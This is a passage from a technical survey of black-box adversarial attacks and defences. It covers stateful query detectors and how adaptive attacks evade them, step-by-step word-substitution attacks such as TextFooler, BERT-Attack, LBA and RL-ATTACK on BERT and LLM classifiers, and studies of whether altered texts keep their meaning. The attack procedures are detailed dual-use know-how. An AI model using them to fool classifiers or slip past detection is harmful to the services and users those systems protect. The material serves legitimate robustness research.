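The third method, from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, uses no randomness. For each query, it computes how the model's scores depend on the image, then searches for probabilities that would mislead an attacker's gradient estimate. This adds about 15% to computing time. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 queries, it cut Square Attack's success rate from 99% to 31% and SignHunter's from 99% to 15%. The tests also covered Bandits and BruSLe, but no label-only, transfer or white-box attacks.

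On ImageNet, the defence changed the class probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from some classes to others. Yet the misleading gradient still points partly in the right direction. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle between it and the true gradient stayed around 25 to 28 degrees. For very small random steps, an angle of 28 degrees would make the attacker misjudge only about 16% of candidates. Square Attack takes large steps, so this calculation cannot fully explain why the defence works against it.

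The adaptive tests of gradient confusion are weak. The unmodified attack had a success rate of 34%, compared with 24% when it averaged ten responses per image and 30% when it reversed direction. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence always returns the same scores for the same image. Neither tactic was designed for this defence, so the tests don't show how well it would resist an attack tailored to it.

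### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Altered scores do not affect a label-only attack, but the attack still has to send many similar images, which stateful detection looks for. Most detectors of adversarial examples judge one image at a time, and *AdvQDet* (2024) notes that they cannot detect the intermediate queries of a black-box attack. Many of those queries are failed attempts that the model still classifies correctly.

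In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed keeping a temporary history of each user's queries. A neural network converts each image into a short list of numbers and is trained to give similar-looking images similar lists. Comparing pixels directly would be easier to evade, because a slight rotation or shift changes many pixel values. The detector measures the average distance between a new query and its nearest neighbours in the history, and flags the query if that distance is too small. The service then closes the account, either immediately or after a random delay that hides which query was flagged, so an attacker must keep opening new accounts.

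The threshold determines how often the detector wrongly flags honest users. Chen and colleagues set it so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would get 1,000 false alarms, and Chen and colleagues say a lower rate may be necessary in practice. Real customers may also send several photographs of the same scene, a case that random images from a dataset don't cover. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) lists unexpected similarity between harmless queries as a source of false alarms.

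*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the neural network with fingerprints, sets of short codes computed from parts of the image. Similar images share many codes, so the service can search millions of past queries quickly. It compares each new image with all stored queries and rejects any close match, so switching accounts does not help the attacker. The store needs clearing from time to time, for example every day or two.

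Li and colleagues tested five attacks, including HopSkipJump and two versions of NES. Blacklight detected four of them within two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack within 40 on average. None of the attacks succeeded when the service rejected every flagged query. The 2019 detector, which clears its history after each detection, flagged less than 2% of the attack queries in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Attackers who carried on after detection succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

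These results are for attackers who do not try to evade the detector. Chen and colleagues also studied attackers who disguise each query to look unlike earlier ones, and found that their defence remained secure. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the exact gradient at every query and so needs far fewer queries. Blacklight detected all such attacks modelled on the Carlini and Wagner method, but only 81% of those modelled on PGD.

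Later evidence is less favourable. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), these defences all compare each new query with stored ones using a similarity threshold, and differ mainly in how they represent the images. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports that newer attacks can adjust their changes to make queries just different enough to avoid detection, and therefore considers detectors that compare queries one pair at a time vulnerable to adaptive attacks. The 0% attack success rate reported for Blacklight is not a reliable guide to how it would perform against these attacks.

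A detector that looks for similar queries cannot recognise an attack from a single query. Square Attack sometimes succeeds on its first query, as it often did against VGG-16. Chen and colleagues also state that their method cannot detect transfer attacks.

Detection could still strengthen defences that change the scores. An attacker faced with randomised scores would naturally average them, but this requires sending the same image repeatedly, which is the easiest pattern to detect.

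### Changing the model itself

A change to the model can help against one kind of attack and hurt against another. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each training step. They attacked each model at ε = 8/255, using Square Attack with 500 queries and a transfer attack built on ten surrogates.

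| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy, Square Attack | Robust accuracy, transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 13% | 48% |

Zimmer and Karame explain the contrast by how smoothly the model's loss changes from one image to the next. A higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother model, and an attacker must change an image more to make such a model err. But surrogates are usually smooth as well, so their gradients resemble those of a smooth target and their adversarial examples transfer to it more easily. A model that does well against Square Attack may therefore have no resistance to a transfer attack.

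Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 38 percentage points against Square Attack and 18 points against the transfer attack, compared with the best single model that Zimmer and Karame found by tuning. Accuracy on unaltered images was one point lower, and training took up to 40 GPU hours per model.

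## Query attacks on text classifiers and language models

A text classifier sorts writing into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. Query attacks on it use the same trial and error as attacks on images, but text has no equivalent of shifting a pixel by 4/255. The smallest possible change is to one character or one word, and even that can alter the meaning. Replacing "good" with "fine" and replacing "good" with "bad" both change a single word, so limiting the number of changed words does not guarantee that the correct label stays the same.

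### What replaces the perturbation budget

Most attacks give each word a list of permitted substitutes. *S-GBT* (2026) defines the allowed versions of a text with N words as

S_adv(x) = {(w′_1, …, w′_N): each w′_i is w_i or a member of S(w_i)}

S(w_i) contains the k words closest to w_i in an embedding space, where each word is a list of numbers and words with similar uses are close together. With 50 substitutes per word, a 20-word sentence has 51²⁰ (about 10³⁴) possible versions.

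Many attacks also check the whole text, because substitutions that are acceptable individually can still add up to nonsense. A separate neural network called a sentence encoder converts the original and altered texts into lists of numbers, and the attack measures their similarity as the cosine of the angle between them. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require this similarity to stay above a threshold. Like ε, the threshold limits how far the altered input can differ from the original, but it is less dependable because the encoder can make mistakes. Papers also report the share of words changed, and some limit it.

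### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues' TextFooler attack needs the model's confidence scores. It first finds the words that most affect the model's prediction, then replaces them one at a time.

1. Query the original text, then query it again with each word deleted in turn.
2. Rank the words by how much their deletion lowers the score of the correct label. Drop common function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking.
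3. For the highest-ranked word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the original word.
4. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech.
5. Put each remaining candidate into the text and discard those that lower the sentence similarity too far. Query the model with the rest.
6. If any candidates change the label, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
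7. Otherwise, keep the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most, and return to step 3 with the next word.

The importance of word w_i is

I(w_i) = F_y(X) − F_y(X without w_i)

where F_y is the score of the correct label. If deleting the word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's score. With two classes, that doubles the importance, since one score rises by as much as the other falls.

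Suppose a classifier correctly labels "the clumsy script wastes a gifted cast" as negative. The scores here are invented.

| Deleted word | Score for "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | |
| the | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| clumsy | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| script | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| wastes | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| a | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| gifted | 0.94 | −0.04 |
| cast | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Ranking the words takes eight queries and puts "clumsy" first. Among its near-synonyms, TextFooler rejects "clumsily" because it is an adverb and "lumbering" because it fails the similarity check, without querying the model for either. The model's negative score is 0.81 with "awkward", 0.76 with "ungainly" and 0.66 with "inelegant". TextFooler keeps "inelegant" and moves on to "wastes".

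The score is 0.58 with "squanders", 0.47 with "misuses" and 0.41 with "underuses". With either of the last two, the model outputs "positive". TextFooler selects "misuses", despite its higher score, because its sentence similarity is 0.93, compared with 0.90 for "underuses". The final sentence, "the inelegant script misuses a gifted cast", took 14 queries to find and has two of its seven words changed.

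TextFooler's ranking of words accounts for much of its effect. Jin and colleagues tested the attack on BERT, a 2018 language model that learned to fill in missing words and that they trained further to classify film-review sentences. The attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When it replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

The similarity check makes the attack somewhat harder. Without it, accuracy on the same sentences fell to 6.2% instead of 11.5%, and the attack needed 131 queries on average instead of 166. The success rate of a text attack therefore depends on the similarity threshold, much as that of an image attack depends on ε. In the written description, TextFooler compares each candidate with the original text, but in the pseudocode it compares each candidate with the current, partly altered text, which would let small shifts in meaning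 accumulate.

### BERT-Attack: substitutes that fit the context

TextFooler takes its near-synonyms from a fixed list that doesn't depend on the sentence. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the attack replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". The two words are close in one sense of "show", but not the one used here.

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to propose substitutes. It ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, and tries to replace only the most important ones. It then runs a separate copy of BERT once on the whole text and takes the words to which BERT assigns the highest probability at each position. This step uses no queries because the copy runs on the attacker's computer.

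The attack leaves the original word visible during this step because if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT could just as well propose "dog". Even with the word visible, BERT doesn't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms, since "good" and "bad" fit the same sentences. For sentiment classifiers, the attack therefore uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms. It tries the remaining candidates in turn and stops as soon as one changes the label. TextFooler instead tests all the candidates for a word and, among those that change the label, picks the one most similar to the original.

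The table compares the two attacks on BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies Li and colleagues report before and after the attack.

| Texts | Average length in words | TextFooler (2019) | BERT-Attack (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 85%, 6.1%, 1,134 | 87%, 4.4%, 454 |
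| Business reviews (Yelp) | 157 | 93%, 12.8%, 743 | 95%, 4.1%, 273 |
| Short news items (AG's News) | 43 | 87%, 22.0%, 357 | 89%, 15.4%, 213 |
| Real and fake news articles | 885 | 80%, 11.7%, 4,403 | 84%, 1.1%, 1,558 |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 8 | 96%, 18.5%, 60 | 92%, 12.4%, 16 |

The success rates are similar, so BERT-Attack's main advantage is that it uses fewer queries and changes fewer words. Long texts take more queries because ranking the words takes one query per word. On IMDB, ranking accounts for about 215 of BERT-Attack's 454 queries.

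These results come from models that were current in 2019 and 2020. The networks before BERT were easier to fool. On IMDB, TextFooler reduced the accuracy of an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 0.3%. Jin and colleagues also found it easy to make a classifier call a real news article fake, but much harder to make it call a fake article real.

An attacker who relies on transfer instead of queries does much worse. Two older networks correctly classified 84% and 85% of the IMDB examples that had fooled BERT. Transfer was more successful on SNLI, where two other networks correctly classified 55% and 58%.

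### Searching with labels alone

A label-only attacker cannot rank words by deleting them, because removing one word rarely changes the label. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead replaces words with random synonyms until the label is wrong. Then, as the Boundary Attack does with images, it works back from the misclassified input towards the original, trying to restore as much of the text as possible.

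Labels are more informative from that starting point. Suppose the model classifies "the awkward screenplay squanders a talented ensemble" as positive. If the attack changes "screenplay" back to "script" and the label stays positive, that position matters little, so the original word can stay. If changing "awkward" back to "clumsy" makes the label negative again, that position is important, so the attack restores "awkward".

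TextHacker records these results in a table with a weight for every candidate word at every position. When a swap leaves the label wrong, the new word gains 0.5 and the old word loses 1, so the position's total falls by 0.5. When a swap restores the correct label, the attack makes the opposite adjustments, and the total rises by 0.5. In each step the attack selects at most five changed words, favouring positions with low totals, and either restores the original words or tries other synonyms. It also keeps four versions of the text and sometimes mixes two of them, which helps it move on from versions that small changes can't improve.

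Yu and colleagues allowed only four synonyms per word and counted an attack as successful only if it changed fewer than 25% of the words. The invented sentence in the TextFooler example would fail that test, with two changes in seven words. These are the results for BERT:

| Texts | Query limit | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 2,000 | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 63.2% | 6.7% |
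| AG's News | 2,000 | 63.2% | 11.9% |
| SNLI | 500 | 70.3% | 15.0% |

Without the weight table, the attack still succeeded on 79.6% of IMDB reviews but changed 6.2% of the words. The weights therefore help mainly in identifying which words the attack can restore. TextHacker also beat two score-based attacks on IMDB, but both were slow evolutionary searches. Yu and colleagues did not compare it with TextFooler or BERT-Attack.

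TextHacker also attacked Amazon's commercial sentiment-analysis service with 20 IMDB reviews and succeeded on 15 of them. Two earlier label-only attacks succeeded on 13 each. A difference of two reviews is too small to rank the methods.

### Label-only attacks with few queries

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids querying the model with unpromising texts. The attack starts like TextHacker and proposes one random substitution at a time, but it estimates how promising each new text is before querying the model. The estimate is the product of a number that reflects how often changes at that position have appeared in earlier successful texts and a score that combines sentence similarity, the share of words changed, grammar and fluency. LBA accepts a proposal with a probability that depends on how its estimate compares with the current text's, and queries the model only with accepted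 proposals. Unlike many earlier attacks, it can also revisit positions it has already changed.

The table compares LBA with TextFooler on BERT, using film-review sentences of about 20 words (MR) and full IMDB reviews. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words changed.

| Texts | Query limit | TextFooler, sees scores | LBA, sees labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 14%, 11.4% | 91%, 14.0% |
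| MR | 150 | 73%, 14.9% | 95%, 12.1% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40%, 3.1% | 87%, 4.2% |
| IMDB | 1,000 | 75%, 5.4% | 93%, 3.7% |

On images, label-only attacks need more queries than the best attacks that see scores. In this comparison, the label-only attack does better, partly because TextFooler uses its first queries to rank every word, while LBA changes many words at once and often gets a wrong label almost immediately. LBA also has a looser similarity requirement, because it weighs similarity against other qualities, whereas TextFooler rejects any substitution that fails its similarity check. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ranking every word wastes queries when the limit is tight, but weak evidence that scores are of little use to an attacker.

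The other label-only attacks that Guo and colleagues tested had the same success rates as LBA because all of them used the same random start. The attacks differed in how much of the original text they recovered. On IMDB with 400 queries, the best of the others changed 14.1% of the words, more than three times as many as LBA.

### Large language models as classifiers

Word substitution also works against large language models used as text classifiers. With 50 queries per MR sentence, LBA succeeded on 90% of texts against LLaMA 2, 97% against Vicuna and 72% against a GPT-4o model. With 200 queries per Yelp review, the rates were 63%, 75% and 51%. LBA had to change more words to fool the GPT-4o model than the other two, about 20% in the MR sentences and 22% in the Yelp reviews, compared with 11% and 10% for Vicuna. All three models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so these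 rates may not apply to current systems.

In *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025) attacked Llama 3 and five smaller models using the models' output scores. The standard method, which ranks words one by one and replaces them with dictionary synonyms, fooled Llama 3 on 98% of IMDB reviews. Successful attacks averaged 430 queries and changed 7% of the words.

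They then looked for a way to find important words with fewer queries. One existing method deletes each half of the text in turn, picks the half whose removal lowers the score more, and splits that half again. In a review of 215 words, this finds an influential word in about 16 queries instead of 215. But the attack has to repeat the search for each further word, and it can miss the most important ones. Against Llama 3, it needed 547 queries in total and changed 10% of the words, both more than with the full ranking.

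A better compromise first finds the most influential sentence and then ranks the words inside it. Against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, this cut the average number of queries from 425 to 362 with almost no drop in the success rate. Against Llama 3, it needed 436 to 459 queries, depending on the settings, and saved no queries. The saving seems to depend on both the model and the length of the text.

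Success also depends on the model and the task. Belde and colleagues fooled DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on only about 70% of IMDB reviews, even though the attack could change any number of words. *WADBERT* (2026) describes a detector of malicious web requests whose accuracy stayed between 63% and 84% under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and two similar attacks. Web requests contain little ordinary English, which probably makes synonym substitution less effective.

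### RL-ATTACK: learning which substitutions work

TextFooler and BERT-Attack generate the same substitutes for every target model. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the attacker on one target, using only the scores that the target returns.

The attacker is a copy of BERT that gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being a good substitute at each position. During training, it replaces a few random words, queries the target and receives a reward equal to the drop in the correct label's score. Training follows an estimate of the gradient of the average reward, computed with the same rule as in the NES attack on images. If a substitution lowers the correct label's score from 0.92 to 0.42, the reward is 0.50, and training makes that substitution more likely. A substitution that raises the score gets a negative reward and becomes less likely. About 0.6 million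 of the attacker's 109.5 million parameters change during training.

To attack a new text, RL-ATTACK deletes each word in turn to find the three most influential ones, then tries up to 40 substitutes for each. Chen and colleagues tested it on natural language inference, where a model classifies whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack may alter only the second sentence. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each attack and the average number of queries on SNLI and MNLI, two standard collections of such sentence pairs.

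| Attack | SNLI | MNLI, matched genres |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.0%, 60 | 9.6%, 78 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.4%, 16 | 7.9%, 19 |
| RL-ATTACK before training | 5.7%, 18 | 3.0%, 14 |
| RL-ATTACK after training | 2.0%, 13 | 0.9%, 15 |

Most of this effect is present before any training. The untrained version reduces accuracy to 5.7% and 3.0%, and reinforcement learning lowers it by another two to four percentage points. The query counts also exclude the queries used in training. An attacker who wants to alter one sentence would need all of those queries for that sentence, while one who plans to alter thousands could spread them across all the sentences.

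RL-ATTACK is also less constrained than TextFooler, because it doesn't check grammar or part of speech. In one of the paper's examples, it replaces the full stop after the last word with the letter "g", which changes BERT's answer. A reader would take this for a typo, so the meaning stays the same, but a spelling checker could catch it.

Chen and colleagues report that the attack altered 5.1% of the text on SNLI, compared with 18.5% for TextFooler. Changing one word in an eight-word sentence alters 12.5% of it, so the 5.1% is probably a share of both sentences, including the unaltered first one. If so, the two percentages are not comparable.

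### Model size and the cost of an attack

A query to a large model takes far more computation than one to a small model, so the number of queries alone doesn't show how much computation an attack requires. Processing a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words) with a model of N parameters takes about 2 × N × L arithmetic operations. A text of 200 tokens therefore takes about 0.2 trillion operations on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.8 trillion on one with 7 billion.

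In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) compared attacks by the computation they used against classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Each attack adds a short string of tokens to the text without changing the original words. The simplest is a query attack that tries ten random tokens at a time until the label changes or the budget runs out. BEAST, a stronger one, builds a 25-token string one token at a time, comparing 49 candidates at each step, so a full run takes about 1,200 scores. The third, GCG, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens.

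Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On IMDB reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Howe and colleagues saw similarly mixed results with the two query attacks. Success did rise smoothly with the attacker's computation, though, for every attack and model family.

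Attacks on large and small Qwen2.5 models needed similar numbers of steps. Attacking a larger model took more computation only because each step required more.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computation an attack needs, on average, before it succeeds half the time. They compared chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger size gave much more protection against GCG, which tests 128 candidates at every step, than against a query attack that uses ready-made templates and needs less computation. The computation needed rose 20-fold for GCG, from 20 to 400 trillion operations, but only 2.8-fold for the template attack, from 8.2 to 22.8 trillion. After ten steps, GCG's success rate was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

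Much of the 20-fold increase in compute comes from the larger model having about 15 times as many parameters, so the same number of steps would take roughly 15 times as much compute. The total for the attack that uses less compute also includes a separate model that checks each answer. That model is the same size in every test, so the total depends less on the target's size.

An attacker with a copy of the model pays for this computation directly, but one who queries a commercial service pays the listed price. A larger model therefore protects the provider of such a service only if it raises the price of a query or the number of queries the attack needs.

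## Whether the altered inputs still mean the same

An attack program can check whether the model's answer has changed, but it assumes that the correct answer has not. If the alteration also changes the correct answer, the model's new answer may be right, but the program still counts it as an error in the success rate.

Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, give an example from natural language inference. The first sentence is "a kid with red hat is running" and the second is "a kid is running", which follows from the first. If the attack changes "kid" to "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. A model that now answers "neutral" is right, and training it on this pair with the old label would teach it that a running kid must be a girl.

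An attack can also change the meaning of a film review. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists ten randomly chosen TextFooler attacks on BERT. In one of them, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT's classification changed from positive to negative. A reader who saw only the altered sentence might well call it negative too.

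### Keeping the label and keeping the meaning

Morris and colleagues separate several requirements that attack papers often treat as one. An altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, share most of its characters with the original, or look untampered with. Which of these matter depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay needs correct grammar, while someone distributing an illegal PDF can alter it obviously, because the readers know about the changes and don't mind.

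A text that keeps its meaning usually keeps its correct label. But replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning and can still change the correct label for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Substitutions that change the meaning but not the label are probably more common. For example, a substitution can garble a critic's point about the script in a review that remains clearly unfavourable.

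The success rate depends on the correct label, so if a garbled review is still unfavourable and the model classifies it as favourable, the model has made a genuine error. But many attack papers also claim that their changes preserve meaning, and most of the criticism is about that claim.

### The attackers' own tests

Jin and colleagues had people evaluate 100 altered film-review sentences that had fooled an LSTM and 100 altered inference examples that had fooled BERT. The evaluators rated grammar, labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, and judged whether each altered sentence was similar to its original. Two native English speakers with university-level education did each task.

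| Test | Film reviews | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals, out of 5 | 4.22 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered sentences, out of 5 | 4.01 | 4.27 |
| Altered sentence got the same label as its original | 92% | 85% |
| Similarity (1 = similar, 0.5 = ambiguous, 0 = dissimilar) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Even these favourable results lower the success rate. TextFooler fooled BERT on about 96% of the inference examples. If the correct label had changed in 15% of those cases, the genuine error rate would be about 81%. The true figure is probably a little higher, because people sometimes disagree about the labels of unaltered sentences too.

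Li and colleagues report that human evaluators found the texts altered by BERT-Attack fairly fluent and thought they kept most of their meaning. Automatic similarity scores, from the same kind of sentence encoder that TextFooler uses, were 0.86 for IMDB film reviews, 0.63 for short news items and 0.40 for inference. The last score is hard to interpret because Jin and colleagues found such scores less stable for texts of ten words or fewer.

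### What happened when other researchers asked

Morris and colleagues collected ratings for two attacks, TextFooler and an evolutionary search called GeneticAttack. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and had ten crowd workers rate each one. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

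Ratings of whether the altered text kept its meaning averaged 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for a valid example. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Some of these were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

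In a separate test, workers saw single sentences from film reviews and guessed whether a computer had altered each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They judged 43% of TextFooler's sentences to be unaltered, so a casual reader would miss many of the changes.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter filters. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its substitute to 0.9 and the minimum similarity between whole texts, measured with a different sentence encoder, to 0.98. They also rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error. The table compares TextFooler's results against BERT with its usual filters and with the stricter ones. Workers rated only the three review datasets.

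| Texts | Meaning rating, usual filters | Meaning rating, stricter filters | Success rate, usual filters | Success rate, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences (MR) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | | | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | | | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the fall came from the word filter. With only the other two filters in place, success rose again to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker instead made almost no difference. A more thorough search didn't help much either. Under the same strict filters, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of the film-review sentences with an average of 4,432 queries, while TextFooler's search succeeded on 10.6% with an average of 27. The attacks failed mainly because they had few permitted substitutes to choose from.

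These low success rates probably understate how many valid adversarial examples exist. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that a cut-off that gives a good average rating also rejects some acceptable substitutions. In their data, people accepted some substitutions with similarity scores well below those thresholds.

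### Judging one substitution at a time

Hauser and colleagues studied individual word substitutions rather than whole texts. They ran four attacks on BERT, using news items and short Yelp reviews, and drew 100 pairs of original and substitute words from each attack. Crowd workers judged whether replacing the original word with the substitute generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. For another 100 substitutions per attack, the workers saw the changed word highlighted in an 11-word stretch of the text. They gave their ratings on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), where 5 meant "somewhat agree".

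| Attack | Source of substitutes | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | A dictionary of synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Considering context lowered PWWS's ratings the most, because its dictionary lists synonyms that often match a different sense of the word than the one in the sentence. Both attacks that rely on BERT's suggestions got low ratings. Those suggestions fit the sentence but can change its meaning.

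BAE had the worst ratings even though it requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.936, compared with 0.2 for BERT-Attack. A high similarity score from a sentence encoder therefore does not guarantee that the altered text keeps its meaning.

To get from single words to whole texts, Hauser and colleagues counted an altered text as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If q is the share of valid substitutions and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that changed i words, the share of valid attacks is approximately

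P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so a text with one substitution has a 24% chance of being valid, one with three has a 1.4% chance, and one with five has less than a 0.1% chance. Averaged over all successful attacks, the chance of being valid is about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Hauser and colleagues conclude that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

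This estimate is rough because the formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent, while some texts contain many words with good synonyms and others very few. In the extreme case where every substitution is valid in 24% of texts and none is valid in the rest, 24% of attacks would be valid instead of 4%. Hauser and colleagues argue that their figure is, if anything, too high, partly because people are less likely to accept several changes than one. Their data can't show whether this is right, because nobody rated complete texts.

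The 96% to 99% also refers to meaning. It doesn't imply that the correct label changed in nearly every case.

### A filter that barely filtered

TextFooler's pseudocode checks each candidate's similarity to the current, partly altered text instead of to the original. Hauser and colleagues measured the effect of correcting this comparison and then of raising the thresholds.

| Version of TextFooler | Success on news items | Success on Yelp reviews |
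|---|---|---|
| No sentence filter | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| Original filter | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same threshold, compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Also with word similarity of at least 0.8 and sentence similarity of at least 0.9 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The original filter lowered the success rate by only one to four percentage points. Comparing the altered text with the original text cut the success rate by nearly half on Yelp and by more than two thirds on news. Much of TextFooler's reported success against BERT therefore came from small changes in meaning that added up over several substitutions. At the highest thresholds, the success rates are close to those Morris and colleagues found with different filters.

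The substitutes also help explain BERT's errors, because TextFooler tends to replace informative words with rare ones that don't indicate the correct class. On the news items, the typical word it removed appeared 736 times in BERT's training texts for the task, while the typical substitute appeared only 18 times. About 67% of the removed words were most frequent in texts of the correct class, compared with 25% of the substitutes, which is what chance would give with four classes.

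### Flipping the sentiment itself

An attack on a sentiment classifier could succeed trivially by replacing "amazing" with "awful", which reverses the meaning. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elephant in the Room* that only people can judge whether an attack has changed the meaning like this, since an automatic similarity score may hardly change. Even replacing "good" with "tolerable" can turn a favourable sentence into an unfavourable one.

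Crowd workers evaluated three attacks on an LSTM that classified Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. TextFooler was the only query attack, while the other two used the model's gradients. For each attack at each of two strengths, workers judged 50 altered reviews, half originally positive and half negative. They decided whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, then judged its naturalness and sentiment without the original beside it. Only workers who got at least 80% of a set of control questions right could take part.

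Xu and colleagues conclude that all three methods "cheat" by sacrificing some of the original sentiment to fool the model. TextFooler did better than this suggests. It was the only method that produced good paraphrases, and at the higher attack strength workers found its reviews slightly more natural than unaltered ones. Its agreement with the original sentiment also rose with attack strength, contrary to the trade-off that Xu and colleagues describe.

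TextFooler had an easier task here than in the tests on BERT. It could change at most seven words, and even the stronger setting reduced the model's accuracy only to about 74%. An attack that succeeds only on the easy cases needs fewer doubtful substitutions, so these results don't show that TextFooler's texts are equally good when it fools a model almost every time.

### People as attackers

If strict filters stop most attacks, there may be few valid substitutions, or the search programs may be bad at finding them. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking people to find substitutions.

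In one study, 43 crowd workers tried to fool RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, by replacing single words in 170 IMDB reviews. After each change, they saw how confident the model was, with colours marking the words that influenced it most. They fooled it on 86% of reviews when they could change the meaning freely, but on only 48.8% when they had to preserve the meaning and the grammar.

Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the altered reviews. The table also covers four automatic attacks on the same 170 reviews. The last column is the product of the first two, a rough estimate of how often an attack succeeded and kept the original sentiment.

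| Attacker | Success rate | Successful examples that kept their sentiment | Success with sentiment kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% |
| GeneticAttack | 38.2% | 86% | 33% |

In the study by Mozes and colleagues, people succeeded while keeping the sentiment on about 28% of reviews, well below TextFooler. Academic researchers with experience in language processing had an even lower success rate than the crowd workers. Keeping the sentiment is easier than keeping the meaning, so these results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that people can produce a substantial number of adversarial examples that preserve meaning.

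People used an average of 10.9 queries per valid example, compared with 515 for TextFooler, although the human figure excludes the queries used to colour the words. Among the successful examples that kept their sentiment, naturalness ratings did not differ significantly between the human texts and those from any of the automatic attacks.

One review shows how TextFooler can do well on sentiment and badly in the word-by-word ratings. The original called a film "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had seen, and TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest". The two words aren't synonyms, but the raters saw the whole review, which was still full of complaints, and gave its sentiment the lowest possible score, 1 out of 5. RoBERTa classified the review as positive, which was wrong even though the substitution had reversed the meaning of that sentence.

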